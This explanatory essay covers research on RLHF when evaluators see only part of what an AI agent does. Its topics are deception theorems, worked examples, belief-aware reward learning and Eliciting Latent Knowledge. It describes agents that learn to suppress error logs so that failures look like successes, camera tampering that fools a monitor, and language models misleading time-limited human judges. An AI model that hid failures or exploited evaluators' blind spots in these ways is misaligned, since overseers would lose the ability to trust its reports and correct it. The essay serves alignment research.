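In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF favors in general under *partial observability*, where the evaluator sees only some of what the policy did or caused. They had in mind assistants that browse the web or run commands in the background. A ChatGPT user, for example, could rate an answer without seeing the web pages behind it. An evaluator may also see everything but lack the time or ability to understand it. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's core researchers, told Filan in the podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that this was part of the motivation, although the paper proves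 nothing specific about it.

### What the evaluator sees and believes

In the model, the policy sees the complete state of its environment at every step, but the evaluator does not. A history $h$ is the sequence of states in one attempt at a task, and its *return* $G(h)$ is the sum of the true rewards of those states. The *observation function* $O$ turns the history into what the evaluator sees, $O(h)$. Several histories may produce the same observation.

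The evaluator then has to guess what happened. The *belief* $B(h' \mid o)$ is the probability that the evaluator gives to history $h'$ after seeing observation $o$. It need not be rational, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. Averaging the return over this belief gives the return that the evaluator perceives:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(h) = \sum_{h'} B\big(h' \mid O(h)\big)\, G(h').$$

Suppose an empty log file could mean a history worth 1 point or one worth −5, and the evaluator thinks both are equally likely. The perceived return is then −2, whichever history took place.

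A policy usually produces different histories on different attempts. Its average true return is $J(\pi)$, and its average perceived return is $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. People want a policy with a high $J$, but standard RLHF looks for one with a high $J_{\text{obs}}$. To see why, suppose the evaluator compares two histories according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using perceived returns. (Lang and colleagues include a factor for how consistent the evaluator is, which makes no difference here.) The logarithm of the odds of choosing the first history is then

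$$\log \frac{P(h_1 \succ h_2)}{P(h_2 \succ h_1)} = G_{\text{obs}}(h_1) - G_{\text{obs}}(h_2).$$

Unlimited comparisons determine these odds for every pair. Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as judgments of the histories themselves, so it equates the difference in perceived return with the difference in true return. The reward model therefore scores every history at $G_{\text{obs}}$ plus a constant, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest average score.

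This argument requires the observation function to be deterministic, so that the same history always produces the same observations. If observations vary at random, the odds no longer translate directly into average perceived returns.

Lang and colleagues also assume favorable conditions, with unlimited data, a reward model that fits the data perfectly, and an evaluator whose mistakes follow a known formula. The failures they derive therefore occur even without the reward-model errors that caused overoptimization in the earlier experiments.

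### Looking better while doing worse

An evaluator can be wrong in two directions. The *overestimation error* of a history is the amount by which its perceived return exceeds its true return, or zero if it does not. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which its perceived return falls short, or zero if it does not:

$$E^+(h) = \max\big(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(h) - G(h)\big), \qquad E^-(h) = \max\big(0,\, G(h) - G_{\text{obs}}(h)\big).$$

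Write $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ for the averages of these errors over the histories that a policy produces. Lang and colleagues use them to define two kinds of bad behavior, each relative to a reference policy:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also a higher perceived return.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return.

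Emmons illustrated both to Filan using the example of a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, because the parents think the house is cleaner than it is. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip, so the parents see it, is overjustification. The parents learn something true, but the cleaning takes longer and the child keeps walking in front of the television.

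The paper's main theorem, Theorem 4.5, compares a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that has the highest possible perceived return with a truly optimal policy $\pi^*$. If observations are deterministic, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is not truly optimal, and $\pi^*$ does not have the highest possible perceived return, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both relative to $\pi^*$.

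The proof takes a few lines. For any history, the perceived return minus the true return equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, since at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's histories gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

Writing this equation for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, subtracting the same equation for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

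$$\big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] = \big[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar E^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar E^-(\pi^*) - \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big].$$

Both brackets on the left are positive, because $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ but is worse. So at least one bracket on the right must be positive too. If the first is positive, overestimation has gone up along with perceived return, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, underestimation has gone down along with true return, which is overjustification.

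The equation also shows how much the evaluator's errors must change. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as a lower bound: the policy's advantage from evaluation error is at least as large as its loss in true return. A policy that lowers the true return by 10 points must make the evaluator's errors at least 10 points more favorable.

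When RLHF will favor a worse policy, and how much worse that policy will be, depends on the task, the observations and the evaluator's beliefs. The theorem does not specify either, but two small examples in the paper illustrate this dependence.

### Hiding a failed installation

In the first example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, and the evaluator sees only a log file. The agent first installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point and always produces a success message. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. With probability $p$, the installation succeeds and earns another 10 points. If it fails, the agent loses 5 points and the log shows an error message.

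The agent can also add a short suffix to the command that discards error messages. The log then shows successful installations but not failed ones. The user dislikes hidden failures, so each one lowers the reward by an extra $r$ points.

If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, either the agent stopped, for a return of 1, or it hid a failure, for a return of $1 - 5 - r$. Let $p_H$ be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. The perceived return of this log is

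$$(1 - p_H)\cdot 1 + p_H\,(-4 - r) = 1 - p_H(5 + r).$$

A failure with a visible error message has a return of −4, and the evaluator perceives it correctly. Hiding the error therefore looks better whenever $1 - p_H(5+r) > -4$, that is, when

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}.$$

The threshold does not depend on the chance of success, because the two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails. With $r = 1$, the threshold is 83%, so an evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure still teaches the agent to hide its errors. If the user minds concealment more, less suspicion is enough to prevent it. The threshold falls to 50% at $r = 5$ and 20% at $r = 20$.

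The table shows two cases with $r = 1$. In the first, the installation succeeds 50% of the time and the evaluator assigns a 50% probability to a hidden failure. In the second, the installation succeeds 10% of the time and the evaluator assigns a 90% probability to a hidden failure.

| After installing the drivers | True return, first case | Perceived return, first case | True return, second case | Perceived return, second case |
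|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, the best policy installs CUDA and shows any errors, but the policy that hides them has the highest perceived return. Its perceived return is 1 point higher than the best policy's and its true return is 0.5 points lower, so this deceptive inflation raises the average overestimation error by 1.5 points.

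In the second case, the installation is so unlikely to succeed that the agent should stop. But when it does stop, a suspicious evaluator takes the silent log as a sign of a hidden failure. RLHF therefore favors attempting the installation openly to show that nothing is hidden, even though this lowers the true reward by 3.5 points. Average underestimation falls from 5.4 to zero and there is no overestimation, so this is overjustification without deceptive inflation.

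Changing the evaluator's belief would not help in the second case. If the evaluator were less suspicious, RLHF would favor the policy that hides errors. That policy always looks better than stopping, because it either succeeds visibly or leaves the same log as stopping. The same holds whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, the range in which stopping is best.

### Reassuring a skeptic

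In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Installing NumPy successfully earns 5 points, while a failed attempt loses 1 point and always shows up in the log. By default, a successful installation produces no message. The agent can request verbose logging, which confirms success but loses $r$ points because it fills the log with text the user doesn't want to see.

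A log that shows only Python could therefore mean that the agent installed NumPy quietly or that it never tried. Let $p_D$ be the probability the evaluator gives to a quiet success. The table uses an assumed success rate of 50% and a 1-point penalty for verbose output. It leaves out the value of Python, which is the same in every row.

| After installing Python | True return | Perceived by a skeptic ($p_D$ = 10%) | Perceived by a trusting evaluator ($p_D$ = 90%) |
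|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The quiet installation has the highest true return. With the skeptical evaluator, RLHF favors verbose logging, which gives up 0.5 points of true return to show that the installation worked. With the trusting evaluator, it favors stopping without installing NumPy, since the agent gets most of the credit for NumPy without risking a visible failure. That policy shows deceptive inflation. It also shows overjustification by a small margin, because the evaluator sometimes underestimated the quiet installation by 0.5 points, and an agent that never installs NumPy has no success to underestimate.

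The switch occurs where stopping and verbose logging look equally good. Stopping has a perceived return of $5p_D$. Verbose logging earns $5 - r$ with probability $p$ and loses 1 otherwise, so the threshold is

$$5p_D = p(5 - r) - (1 - p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_D = \frac{p(6 - r) - 1}{5}.$$

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 30%. RLHF favors verbose logging below it and stopping above it. It never favors the quiet installation, whatever the evaluator believes, because a quiet success looks the same as stopping, so a quiet attempt can only lower the perceived return.

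To check both thresholds, Lang and colleagues calculated a simulated evaluator's choice probabilities for 28 pairs of histories, fitted a reward model to those probabilities, and computed the policy with the highest learned reward. They kept the chance of success at 50% and varied the evaluator's belief and the penalty. In the CUDA example, the learned behavior switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it matched the formula in all but four settings, where the agent used verbose logging although the formula predicts that it stops.

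The design of the reward model may explain the exceptions. The formula assumes that the reward model can give each history any score, but the one in the experiment added up a fixed score for each state. Such sums can reproduce the perceived returns exactly in the CUDA example but not in the NumPy example. There, a visible failure lowers the perceived return by 1 point if Python is missing, but by $1 + 5p_D$ if Python is present, because the agent then also loses the benefit of the doubt. A single penalty for failure has to fall between these two amounts, which makes an attempt look less risky than the formula assumes.

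These experiments confirm the algebra in environments built to satisfy its assumptions. They involve no language model, so they cannot show how often RLHF has this effect in practice.

### How far the theorem reaches

DPO has the same problem, because it fits the reward implicit in its policy to the evaluator's choices. If those choices depend on partial observations, the implicit return is again $G_{\text{obs}}$.

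Emmons told Filan that he expects the same trade-off wherever a process maximizes how good people believe the outcome to be. One example besides RLHF would be people choosing between finished products by appearance. The proof supports this view because it uses RLHF only in the first step, to show that training maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$. The remaining steps are arithmetic that applies to any two policies where one looks better than the other but is worse.

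For the same reason, the result holds even if training does not reach an optimum. If perceived return rises and true return falls between two points in training, the later policy must show deceptive inflation or overjustification relative to the earlier one. Emmons thought the theorem would fail for an arbitrary reference policy, and it does if that policy has a lower true return than the trained one. A policy that improves on its reference in both perceived and true return need not show either failure.

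The problem disappears if the evaluator knows exactly what the policy is and how the environment behaves, and reasons perfectly from the observations. Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}}$ then equals $J$ for every policy, because the evaluator's beliefs, averaged over all possible observations, match how often each history happens. In the first CUDA case, an evaluator who knew that the agent hides its errors would read every silent log as a failure worth −5. Successes are worth 11 and occur half the time, so the policy's perceived return would be 3, its true return. Such an evaluator could give correct feedback without any observations by calculating the policy's average return.

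Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Ordinary RLHF asks people to compare histories, and a person with one fixed belief gives a silent log the same score whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. Good judgment alone does not solve this. Emmons gave Filan the example of a robot that works in a room without a camera. An evaluator with well-calibrated expectations of what robots do there may still be unable to tell what this one did.

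Filan raised the further difficulty that evaluators' beliefs also shape the policy. It learns to prove its honesty if they expect deception, and to deceive them if they don't. Emmons and his coauthors had considered whether evaluators could choose their beliefs strategically to get better behavior. In the first CUDA case they could, because an evaluator who is more than 83% suspicious gets the truly best policy. In the second case and in the NumPy example, no belief achieves this with standard RLHF, although a learning system that knew the evaluator's belief could sometimes recover the true return.

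Changing how the evaluator chooses between histories would not always help either. Lang and colleagues describe a task in which no pattern of feedback makes RLHF single out the best policy. The task has three outcomes, two of which look identical to the evaluator. The best policy aims for the better of these two, at a small risk of ending in the third. If the feedback favors the two that look identical, training produces a policy that reaches the worse one, because it can reach that one for certain. Feedback that favors the third outcome produces a policy that goes there instead.

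The model also assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment and not directly on the policy's actions. This excludes AI systems that report on their own work. Lang and colleagues mention an asset manager that tells clients their savings are growing when they are not. In the version by Li and colleagues, what the evaluator sees can depend on the entire record, including actions, and the inequality still holds. The proof compares only true and perceived returns, so it applies whether the evaluator's mistake comes from a missing log entry or a false report.

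*RLHS* (2025) points out that bad advice often does its harm after the interaction, when the user acts on it. This is another limit of the model, in which everything that matters to the user happens during the interaction. The arithmetic would still apply if histories included those later events and the evaluator had to predict them, but the two examples do not cover such cases. Showing evaluators more of the interaction would not reveal what happens afterward.

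### Is it deception?

Lang and colleagues base their term on a definition from Park and colleagues' 2024 survey of AI deception. Under that definition, a system must systematically cause false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The rise in overestimation stands for the false belief, and the rise in perceived return for the other goal. The definition does not refer to what happens inside the policy, so a policy can meet it without representing the evaluator's beliefs or intending to change them. Lang and colleagues contrast this with deceptive alignment, a hypothetical case in which an AI system pretends to share human goals while planning a later takeover.

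Emmons told Filan that he had deliberately left intent out of his definition of deception. He imagined a robot that opens a refrigerator door and a confused evaluator who then believes the robot has cleaned the whole house. It would seem odd to call this deception if the robot was only trying to open the refrigerator. He thought the word would fit much better if training had reinforced opening the door because evaluators then gave more approval. His definition is meant for policies shaped by trial and error in this way.

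The word suits the CUDA example well. Throwing away error messages only conceals failures, and training favors it because the resulting logs look better. The word suits the NumPy example less well, because the agent stops after installing Python and does nothing to the log. The overestimate comes entirely from the evaluator's trust. People would call a builder dishonest for leaving out the insulation behind a finished wall, but partly because the builder knows the client expects it, and the definition doesn't require the agent to have any such knowledge.

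The choice of reference policy also affects what counts as deceptive. Emmons described to Filan a robot that could read a phone book aloud. Compared with that robot, a silent one leaves people knowing less, but no one would say it deceives them about the phone book's contents. Measuring only people's errors about return excludes this case, because nobody's reward depends on the phone book. Using the truly optimal policy as the reference also helps, because that policy does the task and doesn't teach people things just to inform them.

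Filan objected that the truly optimal policy might happen to tell people a lot that is hard to convey. A trained policy that told them less could then still count as deceptive, even if it did nothing to mislead them. Emmons agreed that a reference other than the optimal policy might be more sensible then. He and his coauthors had considered letting users of the definition choose their own reference, but decided against it because the choice changes the definition's meaning so much that people could easily pick a bad one.

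A policy can meet the definition of "overjustification" without making any extra effort to justify its behavior to the evaluator. Suppose the best option is worth 10 points but looks the same as a disaster worth −100. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, the best option's perceived return is −45. Another option is worth 4 points and looks the same as one worth 2, so its perceived return is 3 under the same assumption. RLHF favors the option worth 4 because the best option looks dangerous. Average underestimation falls from 55 points to 1 and true return falls by 6, which meets the definition. The evaluator still slightly underestimates the chosen policy, so an underestimated policy is not necessarily the best one.

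Filan asked whether overjustification is worth worrying about, since someone who fears that an AI system might be doing harm may welcome the extra information. Emmons saw it as a loss that comes with being cautious, not as a new danger. He also took it as a sign that RLHF rewards informing people about good work as well as deceiving them about bad work. The size of the loss depends on the task. In the NumPy example, the skeptic loses 0.5 points and gets a log that leaves no doubt about what happened. In the second CUDA case, the user loses 3.5 points because the agent, instead of stopping, attempts an installation that fails nine times out of ten.

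## Can feedback from partial observations be corrected if the evaluator's beliefs are known?

Feedback from partial observations can sometimes be corrected this way, because a learning system that knows what the evaluator believed can credit the feedback to the behavior the evaluator had in mind instead of to what the policy really did. For example, when the simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp a ball, standard RLHF treats the evaluator's approval as approval of a hand in front of a ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) points out that if we know the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, we can infer that the evaluator likes grasping and reward it from then on.

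But even if we know the evaluator's beliefs exactly, several goals can still fit all the feedback, and some of those goals favor bad behavior.

### What the feedback determines

Lang and colleagues worked out how much a learner can infer if it knows the beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons. They put the beliefs into a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, where the row for observation $o$ and the column for history $h$ contain the belief $B(h \mid o)$ at their intersection. Multiplying $\mathbf{B}$ by the true returns $G$ gives the return the evaluator perceives for each observation. The evaluator's choices reveal the differences between these perceived returns. Standard RLHF treats these as differences in true return, while a learner that knows the beliefs instead looks for returns that, when multiplied by $\mathbf{B}$, reproduce the evaluator's choices.

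Two sets describe what it can find. The *kernel* of $\mathbf{B}$, written $\ker \mathbf{B}$, contains every change to the returns that averages out to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the observation. The other set reflects the assumption that a history's return is the sum of the rewards of its states. A matrix $\Gamma$ does this addition, and its *image*, $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, contains every list of returns that such sums can produce. According to Theorem 5.2, a return function $\tilde G$ leads to exactly the same choice probabilities as the true $G$ if and only if

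$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

where $c$ is a constant. Adding the same constant to every return does not change which policy is best, so $c$ is harmless. The overlap $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$ is the *ambiguity*, and it can matter a great deal.

If two return functions $G$ and $\tilde G$ lead to the same choices, their perceived returns differ by the same constant $c$ for every observation. Each row of $\mathbf{B}$ sums to 1, so multiplying a constant by $\mathbf{B}$ leaves it unchanged. Hence $\mathbf{B}(\tilde G - G - c) = 0$, which means that $\tilde G - G - c$ is in the kernel of $\mathbf{B}$. Conversely, adding an element of the kernel to a return function changes no perceived return and therefore no choice.

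### Two goals with the same feedback

Suppose an agent can write a report with sources it has checked, write one with sources it has invented, or write nothing. The evaluator can't tell the two reports apart and thinks each is equally likely. The true returns are 4 for checked sources, −2 for invented sources and 0 for no report. Now consider a false goal that swaps the values of the two reports:

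$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ -2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Under either goal, a finished report has a perceived return of 1 and no report has a perceived return of 0, so the evaluator prefers a report 73% of the time. One goal calls for checking sources and the other for inventing them, but no amount of feedback can show which goal the evaluator has. Any values for checked and invented sources that average 1 would fit the feedback equally well, including −999,998 points for checked sources and a million for invented ones.

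If each history produces one fixed observation and at least two histories look the same, there are fewer observations than histories, so $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains nonzero vectors. The learner can then recover the goal only if $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ rules out the false alternatives. In the report example, $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ rules out none of them, because each outcome is a separate state that could have any reward.

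Random noise in the observations can do less harm than missing information. Suppose the true return is 4 for a report with checked sources and −2 for one with invented sources. Each kind of report looks like what it is 80% of the time, and the evaluator knows this and initially considers both kinds equally likely. The evaluator then values a report that looks checked at 2.8 and one that looks invented at −0.8. These values give two equations for the two true returns, and the only solution is 4 and −2. Lang and colleagues prove that the true returns can be recovered in general if the evaluator updates their beliefs correctly and considers every history possible, and if the matrix describing the noise can be inverted.

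### Why the goal is recoverable in one terminal example

In the NumPy example, a log that mentions only Python can mean either a quiet NumPy installation or no attempt to install NumPy. Every other log has one explanation, and the learner can use those logs to resolve the ambiguity.

Doing nothing is worth 0, and trying to install NumPy without Python always fails visibly and is worth −1, so a visible failure lowers the return by 1 point. Adding 1 point to the feedback for installing Python and then visibly failing to install NumPy therefore gives the return of installing Python and stopping. A skeptical evaluator values the silent log 0.5 points above that return, and a trusting evaluator values it 4.5 points above. Dividing each difference by the probability that the evaluator assigns to a quiet success (10% if skeptical, 90% if trusting) gives 5 points in both cases, the true value of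 NumPy.

The calculation assumes that returns are sums of state rewards, so a failure lowers the return by the same amount whether or not Python is present. This assumption, which $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ adds, removes the ambiguity entirely. The evaluator must also give a quiet success a probability above zero, since otherwise the feedback would contain no information about its value.

In the CUDA example, however, knowing the evaluator's beliefs isn't enough to recover the true rewards. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the suffix that hides errors. Both kinds of success are worth 10 points, but the feedback reveals only their average under the evaluator's belief. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, a false reward function that gives 0 points for success without the suffix and 20 for success with it fits the feedback equally well.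 Each kind of success is a state that appears in only one history, so feedback on other histories can't separate their values.

In the first CUDA case, showing errors is truly worth 3.5 points and hiding them is worth 3, but under the false goal these values become −1.5 and 8. A learner that settled on the false goal would train the agent to hide errors, even though it knew the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

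### Testing belief-aware learning

As a proof of concept, Lang and colleagues also simulated both examples with $\mathbf{B}$ built into the fitting procedure. The table shows what the agent does after the first installation, with the true return in brackets. The NumPy returns exclude the value of Python.

| Case | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware learning | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion of a hidden failure | Hides errors (3) | Hides errors (3) | 3.5 |
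| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Installs openly (−2.5) | Stops (1) | 1 |
| NumPy, trusting evaluator | Stops (0) | Installs quietly (2) | 2 |
| NumPy, skeptical evaluator | Installs with verbose logging (1.5) | Installs quietly (2) | 2 |

Belief-aware learning found the best policy in three of the four cases where standard RLHF failed. Its failure in the first CUDA case fits the theory, since the feedback leaves the goal ambiguous. The theory predicts ambiguity in the second CUDA case too, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. All ten training runs gave the same policy, so the luck was in which goal the fitting procedure selected from those compatible with the feedback. The theory explains only the two NumPy successes.

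In all three cases where the correction succeeded, the evaluator would have rated the better policy lower. A developer who asked the same evaluator to compare the two policies would therefore conclude that the correction had produced a worse policy.

Where ambiguity remains, belief-aware learning can do more harm than standard RLHF. Lang and colleagues construct a case where some goals compatible with the feedback lead to worse policies. In the report example, standard RLHF gives reports with checked sources and reports with invented ones the same score, but a belief-aware learner that settles on the false goal scores the invented ones higher. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for learning methods that act cautiously while several goals remain possible. Another option is to collect full observations in some cases and use cheaper partial ones in the rest.

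### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

No one will know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 shows that small mistakes about them cause only small mistakes about the goal, provided that there is no ambiguity to begin with. Suppose the learner uses a matrix that differs from $\mathbf{B}$ by at most $\rho$, measured by the most that the difference can stretch a list of returns of length 1. The learner picks the returns $\tilde G$ whose perceived values, under its assumed beliefs, come closest to the evaluator's. If $\rho$ is small enough, then

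$$\|\tilde G - G\| \;\le\; \rho\, \|G\| \; XY\,(12XY^2 + 1).$$

Here $Y$ is the largest factor by which $\mathbf{B}$ can stretch a return function in $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, and $X$ is large when some change of goal barely affects the feedback. The error in any policy's average return is at most $\|\tilde G - G\|$, so choosing the policy that looks best under $\tilde G$ loses at most twice that.

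The NumPy example shows how much the factor $X$ can matter. The learner finds the value of a quiet success by dividing by the probability the evaluator assigns to it. If the learner mistakes the trusting evaluator's 90% for 85%, it calculates a value of 5.3 points instead of the true 5. If it mistakes the skeptic's 10% for 5%, it calculates a value of 10. Overestimating the skeptic's trust harms the policy more, because with an estimate above 12.5%, the learner values a quiet success at less than the 4 points it gives a verbose one and goes back to verbose logging.

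The theorem does not help when the goal is ambiguous, and it covers only mistakes about beliefs. It still assumes that the evaluator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to exact averages over possible histories, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for people. Beliefs also differ from person to person, and in a complex environment no one forms a probability for every possible history.

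### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré replace beliefs about whole histories with beliefs about *features*, the higher-level properties that people care about. For a piece of code, the features might be whether it is valid, how simple it is, and whether it has a security vulnerability. Let $f(h)$ list the true strength of each feature in history $h$, let $\hat f(o)$ list the strengths that the evaluator believes are present after seeing $o$, and let $w$ list how much the evaluator values each feature. The true and perceived returns are then

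$$G(h) = f(h) \cdot w, \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \hat f(o) \cdot w.$$

In the main version of the theory, the evaluator gives the perceived return directly as a number. The learner knows $f$ and $\hat f$ and uses these numbers to find $w$. It can then calculate the true return of any history, including those the evaluator misjudged.

Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if this procedure leaves no ambiguity about the true returns. Their Theorem 2.11 shows that a model is complete whenever the true features of every possible history can be written as a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator believed in at some point. The evaluator may misjudge many observations, but any feature that matters must affect some of the judgments.

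One of their examples involves four pieces of code and four features (vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity). The evaluator believes that none of the code has a vulnerability, but one piece does. The evaluator's ratings would be the same whether vulnerabilities were good or bad, so a learner could end up rewarding them. Adding a fifth piece of code, in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability, solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator rates this piece −7, rates the piece with the missed vulnerability 3, and believes that the vulnerability is the only difference between them. The learner can then infer that a vulnerability is worth −10 and lower the mistaken rating from 3 to −7.

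That last step requires the learner to detect the vulnerability and to know that the evaluator missed it. If it didn't know this, it would take the rating of 3 as evidence that vulnerabilities are acceptable.

Prior knowledge can replace some feedback. In another example, a child rates three stories, none of which she finds scary. From her ratings, we can work out how much she values rule-breaking (−2), nonlinear storytelling (2) and moral lessons (−1), but not scariness. If we already know that the values children place on scariness and moral lessons are equal and opposite, scariness must be worth 1 to her.

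### Belief models built from AI systems

In practice, we can't list every feature a person uses, so Lang and Forré ask when a different model can replace the true one. A model *covers* the true belief model if it can reproduce every combination of true and perceived returns that the true model allows. They prove that a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. If the covering model is still complete, any solution that fits the feedback gives the correct returns.

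In one example, a hand should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid from below and cannot tell the upper squares from the lower ones. The evaluator cares about where the hand is relative to the button, whichever way the scene is turned. A learner that tracks exact positions can express all of this, so its model covers the evaluator's. But the learner could also reward pressing in one arrangement and penalize pressing in its upside-down mirror image by the same amount. The reward and penalty would cancel out in every observation, leaving the goal ambiguous. The ambiguity disappears if the learner also assumes that only pressing can earn reward and that turning or flipping the scene does not change rewards.

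For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose using the internal activations of a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, as the features. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the foundation model on what the evaluator saw, in a way that reproduces the evaluator's blind spots, and record its activations.
2. Fit a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the evaluator's ratings.
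3. Run the foundation model on the full record of what happened and apply the same weights to those activations to estimate the true return.

This would work if a linear translation existed from the activations to the evaluator's features, both for what happened and for what the evaluator believed, even if no one found that translation. Lang and Forré take encouragement from research showing that many human concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations.

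Lang and Forré acknowledge that reproducing the evaluator's blind spots is the most speculative part of their method. If the evaluator lacks information that no one could infer from the observation, the same foundation model can be used for both steps. The method is then ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model receives only the evaluator's observations while it learns from the ratings. If the evaluator sees everything but misunderstands it, the foundation model would have to reproduce that misunderstanding. Lang and Forré suggest instructing it to think like a typical evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They warn that such an instruction may change the model's answers without changing its activations. Researchers have sometimes been able to determine from a model's activations whether a statement was true, even when the model's answer was false.

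Using comparisons instead of ratings creates a further difficulty, because comparisons determine perceived returns only up to an additive constant. In the history-based theory, that constant is harmless because each row of $\mathbf{B}$ adds up to 1. But activations have no fixed total, so a constant shift in the ratings could change the estimated true returns by different amounts for different histories.

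Lang and Forré did not test the proposal. Even if it worked, the probe would have to generalize from the evaluator's observations to full records. Like any learned reward, it would then have to generalize to the new behavior that arises as a policy is optimized against it.

### Asking the AI system what happened

An alternative is to ask the AI system about what the evaluator couldn't see. Truthful answers would bring the evaluator closer to full observation, and no one would have to model the evaluator's mistakes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out the main obstacle. Their organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the problem as open and central to alignment.

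"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a thought experiment in which developers train a model to predict what cameras will show, then search for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so the footage looks fine whatever is really happening. The model may need to represent the tampering internally to predict the footage correctly, but the footage does not reveal it. The problem is how to train the model to report such facts.

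The obvious method is to train a *reporter*, an added component that answers questions using the model's internal state. Suppose the cameras monitor a diamond and we ask whether it is still there. People can supply correct answers for cases they understand. One reporter that fits those answers translates what the model represents about the diamond. Another predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude. The two agree on every case that people judge correctly, but disagree when the footage would fool a person. As in the report example, the training data cannot distinguish them, even though only the first gives the answers we want.

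Recursive reward modeling is a possible response, since assistants could help people recognize the tampering and correct the reporter. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe how this could fail. Training may give the newest model ways of predicting the world that people cannot reconstruct, even with help from earlier AI systems. The assisted evaluator then still has blind spots, and a reporter that predicts the evaluator's conclusions still fits the training data. In terms of the 2018 induction, $A_{k-1}$ may be completely honest and still lack the information needed to judge $A_k$. This worst-case argument shows that assistance might not be enough, but not how often that would happen.

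No one has published a general solution that researchers accept. Lang and colleagues called the problem unsolved in 2024, citing the results of ARC's 2022 prize contest. The Alignment Forum's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page lists it as an open problem, and EleutherAI writes on its project page of the same name that there is no surefire way to recover what a model knows.

Several studies cited by Lang and Forré have made partial progress toward lie detectors for AI systems by training linear probes to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Lang and Forré also cite work that interprets those findings differently. A probe fitted to human labels faces the same difficulty as the reporter, because its accuracy on statements that people can check does not show whether it tracks the truth or what people would believe.

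## Do trained language models exploit what evaluators cannot see?

In experiments, trained language models often exploit what evaluators cannot see, and developers and outside testers have reported similar behavior in leading models. The evidence is clearest when the evaluator cannot see a failure, or when a program checks only part of the work. Evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead careful human judges is weaker. In the best-known study of that claim, the reward model never received the text that the policy was answering questions about, and the policy received only a fragment of it.

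### Judges with a few minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people approved wrong outputs before and after RLHF. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote Python programs. The researchers checked the answers against the judgments of several readers who had worked without a time limit, and checked the programs with an average of 34 tests per problem.

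The evaluators had less information. Thirty-five experienced readers hired online had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

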